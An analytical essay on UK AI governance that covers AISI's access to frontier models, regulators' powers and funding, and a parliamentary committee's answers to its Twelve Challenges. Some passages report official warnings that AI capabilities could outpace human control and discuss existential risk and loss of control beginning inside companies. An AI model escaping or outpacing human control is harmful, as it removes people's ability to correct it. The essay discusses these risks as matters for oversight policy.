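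Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor who sits in the House of Lords, has proposed an independent institute established by statute. This would address a different weakness, which is that AISI is independent of the companies but not of ministers. They moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 by their own decision, and they also want AI companies to invest in Britain. An institute outside ministers' control could publish awkward findings more easily, but it would still need a separate power to obtain models.

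Mythos 5.1 is a hard case for any such power because Anthropic had made the model available only to a group of American organisations. A British law that applied to companies selling models in Britain might not have covered it, even though a hacker with access to it could have attacked British systems from abroad. A broader law could require a company that sells any model in Britain to let AISI test its most capable ones. But if the US government objected, an American company would have to choose between the two governments, and it would probably choose its own.

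The timing of tests is also becoming a problem. On 29 November AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that companies were now using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham read out their warning to a parliamentary committee the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that AISI had also warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

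The two passages that Burnham read out affect what kind of access AISI needs, though neither concerned access to models. The Bletchley agreement treated release to the public as the moment of danger. If a company uses a model internally for months to design its successor, a test shortly before release comes too late to catch anything that goes wrong during that time.

Burnham gave a partial answer in the same hearing, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) provides the transcript. One of the Prime Minister's four principles for AI was that independent experts should be able to check how well developers manage risks, and he suggested that they might work inside the companies' laboratories. That would give them a much earlier view than AISI has had. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept this, since Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence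 about its safety work. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had called for intervention. He described the principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails".

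## Regulators' powers and money, and the Twelve Challenges

AISI examines only the most advanced models. The government's policy leaves tools such as a bank's lending software or a hospital's diagnostic tool to existing regulators. In Chapter 4 of its final report, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said this would work only if regulators had adequate legal powers, coordinated with one another and had enough money.

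### Gaps in regulators' powers

The committee took evidence from four regulators: Ofcom, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. All four said they were well placed to deal with AI in their own sectors. But a regulator is not the best judge of problems outside its remit, and Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, wanted the government to look for gaps in regulation. In February 2024, ministers promised to do so. The committee asked the next government to publish this gap analysis as soon as it could, and to legislate quickly if it showed a need (paragraph 41).

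No government seems to have published it. In their January 2025 reply, Labour ministers said they would make sure regulators had "the right expertise and resources", according to Whittaker. That June another minister, Feryal Clark, wrote in an answer on Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that the government had committed to identifying regulators' "capability needs". This sounds like a narrower exercise, because capability is mostly about staff and skills, and even a well-staffed regulator cannot investigate a company without legal authority.

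The problem came up again in the Lords debate of 4 June 2026. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, said most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament's debates. Lord Holmes, the Conservative who had called the debate, asked her what happened in a field with no competent regulator, a question ministers could have answered with a gap analysis.

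Lloyd pointed instead to the regulating for growth Bill, which would let companies test new products in "sandboxes", or controlled trials. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, feared that a successful trial could lead ministers to set a law aside permanently. As Lloyd described it, the Bill addresses rules that hinder companies, so it would do little for people whom no regulator protects.

### Who directs the regulators

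The same AI tool can concern several regulators, and a company may not know which to ask. The MPs wanted the promised steering committee of officials and key regulators to direct regulators where necessary while respecting their independence (paragraph 45).

They did not explain how it could do both. Suppose the Information Commissioner thinks a bank collects too much personal data for its fraud-detection software, and the Financial Conduct Authority thinks the bank needs all of it. A steering committee could help them agree. But if it ordered one of them to give way, government officials would be helping to overrule an independent regulator, and Parliament would probably have to authorise that.

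Paragraph 46 proposed joint investigations, a simpler way for regulators to refer cases to each other, and more information sharing. The four regulators that gave evidence already had a body for such work, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). In September 2025 the DRCF (2025) announced a government grant of £800,000 for a "one-stop-shop" digital library. The library will help companies navigate the rules, but it does not determine which regulator should take up a complaint. When an MP or peer asked about coordination, Narayan replied in January 2026 that regulators were "already collaborating extensively" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

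### The £10 million and the levy

The government's £10 million would give each of the 14 regulators that had to publish AI plans about £714,000 if divided equally. At paragraph 54, the committee put that amount at 0.0085% of Microsoft's annual UK turnover, which implies a turnover of about £8.4 billion.

The comparison shows how badly a company of that size could outspend a regulator in a long dispute, but not how much money a regulator needs. Microsoft earns much of its turnover from products that have little to do with AI, and regulators have their own budgets besides the £10 million. The MPs also compared only one regulator's share with the company's whole turnover. The full £10 million would be about 0.12% of that turnover, still small but 14 times as large as the single share.

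If a specialist costs £100,000 a year, including overheads, £714,000 pays for seven of them for one year. That might make a difference to a small regulator, but probably not to Ofcom, which was also taking on new duties under the Online Safety Act. Dawes told the MPs that the Treasury had held Ofcom's spending cap flat in cash terms "for many years", and that more work on AI would require new resources. Her evidence supports the committee's conclusion better than the calculation does.

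In paragraph 57, the MPs asked the next government for more money for regulators and suggested that it consider a one-off or recurring levy on industry. They did not say which companies would pay, or how much. Industry already funds some regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority is funded entirely by fees from the firms it regulates, and Ofcom charges broadcasters, telecoms companies and postal firms. But as Ofcom's case shows, if the Treasury caps a regulator's spending, a levy changes who pays without allowing the regulator to hire more staff. Ministers seem not to have taken up the idea.

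In September 2025 the government announced another £2.7 million to develop regulators' capability, as MLex reported in *UK setting up AI assurance fund, investing in regulatory capability* (2025). Computing's *Peter Kyle pushes for AI regulation overhaul to boost UK business* described it as a fund for trying out AI in areas such as energy, aviation and nuclear oversight. The next month ministers announced £8.9 million for 16 projects, according to *Government Backs Tech Innovation Drive To Transform Public Services* (Horton, 2025). The two sums, which included money for delivering medicines by drone, total £11.6 million, only slightly more than the amount the committee had called "clearly insufficient".

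The £8.9 million went through the Regulatory Innovation Office, which the government launched in 2024. SCL reported that ministers wanted the office to help regulators update their rules, speed up approvals and work together. In its account of its first year, the office wrote that it was backing "pro-innovation regulators". It expected its projects to halve approval times for novel foods.

The committee had a different aim. Clark and his colleagues worried that regulators could not afford long investigations, while the new funds mainly help regulators approve things faster. The two aims can overlap. The medicines regulator, for example, is developing an AI tool to analyse interactions between heart drugs, which may free its staff for other work. But in *AI regulation in the UK*, the law firm Bird & Bird noted a shift from the Conservatives, who had expected regulators to use their enforcement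 powers on AI, to Labour, whose AI Opportunities Action Plan encouraged them to promote it.

In January 2026 ministers wrote to 19 regulators. DSIT's *How will regulators enable safe AI powered innovation* asked each to publish a plan for supporting safe innovation and to report on progress every year. MPs could learn a good deal about regulators' workload from these reports if regulators also describe the cases they could not pursue.

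### Twelve problems and provisional answers

In Chapter 8 the committee suggested an answer to each of the Twelve Challenges, and called the result its "starter for ten".

| Challenge | The committee's answer | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Independent tests before use; published figures on bias | 140–141 |
| Privacy | Detailed guidance from regulators; penalties or bans for misuse | 145–146 |
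| Misrepresentation | A law against sexual deepfakes; action against platforms that are slow to remove election deepfakes | 150–155 |
| Access to data | Action against abuses of market power; a National Data Bank; human review of important decisions | 160–162 |
| Access to computing power | Clear terms for using public supercomputers; a study of a National Compute Cluster | 165–166 |
| Black box | Test what models produce, because full explanation may be impossible | 170–171 |
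| Open source | A market with both open and closed models | 175–176 |
| Copyright | Payment for past use, licences and probably a new authority | 185–186 |
| Liability | Guidance on who is liable under existing law; new statute where appropriate | 189 |
| Employment | A review of jobs and skills; help with retraining | 193–194 |
| International coordination | Talks on safety, but no global regime | 203–204 |
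| Existential risk | Mainly a job for the national security services | 209–211 |

In January 2025, ministers replied to these proposals mostly by describing work already under way. Wiggin mentions Ofcom's work on misinformation, the CMA's oversight of digital markets and studies of the effect on jobs.

The demand on sexual deepfakes did become law. Conservative ministers had added an offence of creating these realistic fake images without consent to their Criminal Justice Bill, but Parliament dissolved before passing it. The committee asked the next government to bring back similar provisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create such images or to ask someone else to create them.

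### Can anyone check a black box?

On black boxes, the committee thought policymakers should accept that some models "are and will remain unexplainable". Its recommendation at paragraph 171 is milder. The committee wanted regulators to give priority to testing what these models produce, but also to try to find out how a model reached its answer.

Testing outputs is a sensible place to start. A tester can give a lending model thousands of past applications, count its mistakes, then change one detail, such as the applicant's sex, and see whether the answer changes. The tester doesn't need to understand how the model works. But an applicant can't learn from a low error rate why the bank refused her, and she may need the reason to challenge the decision.

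As well as tests, the MPs wanted trained humans to review every decision that affects someone's rights or standing, such as those on recruitment and insurance (paragraph 161). But they warned in their summary that a "human in the loop" might be "unequal to the power and complexity" of a model, and they did not reconcile the two positions.

Both can be right for some tasks. A recruiter can read a rejected application and judge whether the rejection was reasonable without knowing how the software works. Reviewing the decisions of an insurance model that finds patterns in hundreds of variables is harder. The reviewer must either approve whatever the model recommends or substitute a judgement that may be worse. In its press notice, republished by WiredGov, the committee accepted that such models may predict better than people.

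Human review can also fail when decisions come too fast to check. In the June 2026 debate, Baroness Antrobus described an American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, that killed more than 150 people. She said nobody had checked the outdated target database because the military's AI-supported system was making 1,000 decisions an hour. Training would not have helped a reviewer with that workload. A duty of human review needs some limit on how many cases each person handles, and the committee did not propose one.

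The Commons report's prediction that some models "will remain" unexplainable went further than its evidence. The international scientific report of May 2024, which it cited, said only that researchers "currently cannot" explain these models in terms humans can understand. Researchers have since made some progress. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic traced part of the process by which its model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal step that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with California, the model answered "Sacramento". Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

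This suggests the committee was too pessimistic about what researchers can learn. But it does not yet give regulators a reliable way to explain why a model rejected someone, so the advice to prioritise testing still seems right.

### Bias and the pay gap model

The committee wanted models to be independently tested for bias before they were used. It also wanted developers and deployers (the organisations that use AI tools) to report routinely what they had done about bias in their training data and publish statistics on bias in their results, as companies do for pay gaps.

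Every year, British employers with at least 250 staff must publish the difference between men's and women's average hourly pay. They do not have to close the gap, but publishing it lets staff and journalists ask about it. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants could similarly publish the share of men and women it shortlists.

But bias is harder to measure than pay. Imagine that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the required qualification. Software that made no mistakes would shortlist 50 men and 30 women, so it would look biased if judged by its shortlists but fair if judged by its error rates. Companies would need to publish both figures, and the regulator would have to define them. Developers of general-purpose models would have more trouble than employers, because they cannot know all the ways customers will use their models.

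The government has not adopted this kind of reporting. Its nearest equivalent, according to Whittaker, is a public register of algorithms used in the public sector. As of January 2025, the register was mandatory for central departments and about 85 other public bodies. It lists where the state uses AI but does not measure the results for different groups.

Ministers have also put £11 million into new methods of checking AI systems, as the OECD's entry on the *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes. This may help create the independent testers the committee wanted, though it does not oblige anyone to hire them. Lord Holmes told peers in June 2026 that AI was rejecting young job applicants without their knowledge. Even if they knew, they would have little chance of redress.

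### Paying for copyrighted work

The committee was unusually specific about copyright. A working group of technology, research and creative organisations had failed to agree a voluntary code. At paragraph 186, the MPs said a solution would "inevitably" involve a financial settlement for past infringements, licences for future use and, probably, a new authority to run the scheme. They said the government should impose a solution if the two sides could not agree on one.

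In writing of "past infringements", the MPs took for granted that the law had been broken, but British courts had not settled whether training a model in Britain on unlicensed work is illegal, and they still have not. The High Court rejected Getty Images' copyright claim against Stability AI in 2025, and Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Getty had already dropped its claim about training, so even a victory would not settle whether such training is legal.

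Labour ministers at first preferred an opt-out, under which developers could train on copyrighted work unless the owner objected. They abandoned that preference in March 2026 and published a report concluding that they needed to do more work. In August they answered Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asked for a law forcing developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on. The government said it was considering what role transparency could play, but would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes were workable.

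The closure of DSIT made matters worse. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote to the creative industries minister to ask who was now responsible for AI and copyright. In the letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked about a consultation that ministers had planned to launch that summer on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance.

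Some rights holders have made progress without a new law. Clement-Jones said content providers and AI developers had already signed 274 licensing agreements. In June 2026 Google announced that it would give publishers more control over their work, after the CMA imposed binding requirements on its search business. Lord Black, who chairs the News Media Association, cited this as evidence that technology companies would not leave Britain over proportionate regulation. The CMA's action is also a good example of the committee's preferred approach, in which an existing regulator uses its own powers. Illustrators and small publishers have less bargaining power and would gain most from the authority the MPs proposed.

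### "High impact but low probability"

Existential risk here means the possibility of AI causing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The government's 2023 White Paper called such risks "high impact but low probability", and the committee said in paragraph 209 that this "appears to be accurate".

The evidence in the MPs' report did not establish that the worst outcomes were unlikely. One paragraph earlier, the MPs had quoted the international scientific report, which found "no consensus among experts" on how likely those outcomes were or when they might occur. The probability may be low, but disagreement among experts is not evidence that it is. How much attention a risk deserves also depends on how severe the outcome would be. A 1% chance of everyone in Britain dying is equivalent, on average, to nearly 700,000 deaths.

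The MPs wanted the national security services, supported by AISI, to take primary responsibility for the risk, and told regulators to concentrate on harms in the "here and now". Security officials are used to planning for unlikely disasters and can handle secret information about weapons. But they mostly watch hostile states, terrorists and criminals, while a loss of control could begin with an ordinary mistake at a company. Under this arrangement, regulators would have little reason to look for that mistake, and the security services would have no obvious power to make the company correct it.

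The government has kept roughly the same arrangement. In January 2026 a minister told the Lords that AISI would help to identify "pathways towards any kind of superintelligence", and that its findings would inform existing regulators (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*). Lord Watson, a Labour peer, objected in June that regulating AI at the point of use left out dangers that arise during a model's development. He quoted the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, who thought it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm, even if the AI did not intend it.

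The committee said in paragraph 211 that governments should discuss the risk in international forums if it became more acute. It did not say who would decide whether it had. AISI's directors came close to making that judgement in November 2026, when they warned the Prime Minister that AI could outpace human control. Breese reported that Burnham had already told Labour's conference he wanted a "new global code" on AI to follow Britain's G20 presidency. If it were binding enough, such a code could come close to the global regime that the committee had thought neither realistic nor desirable.
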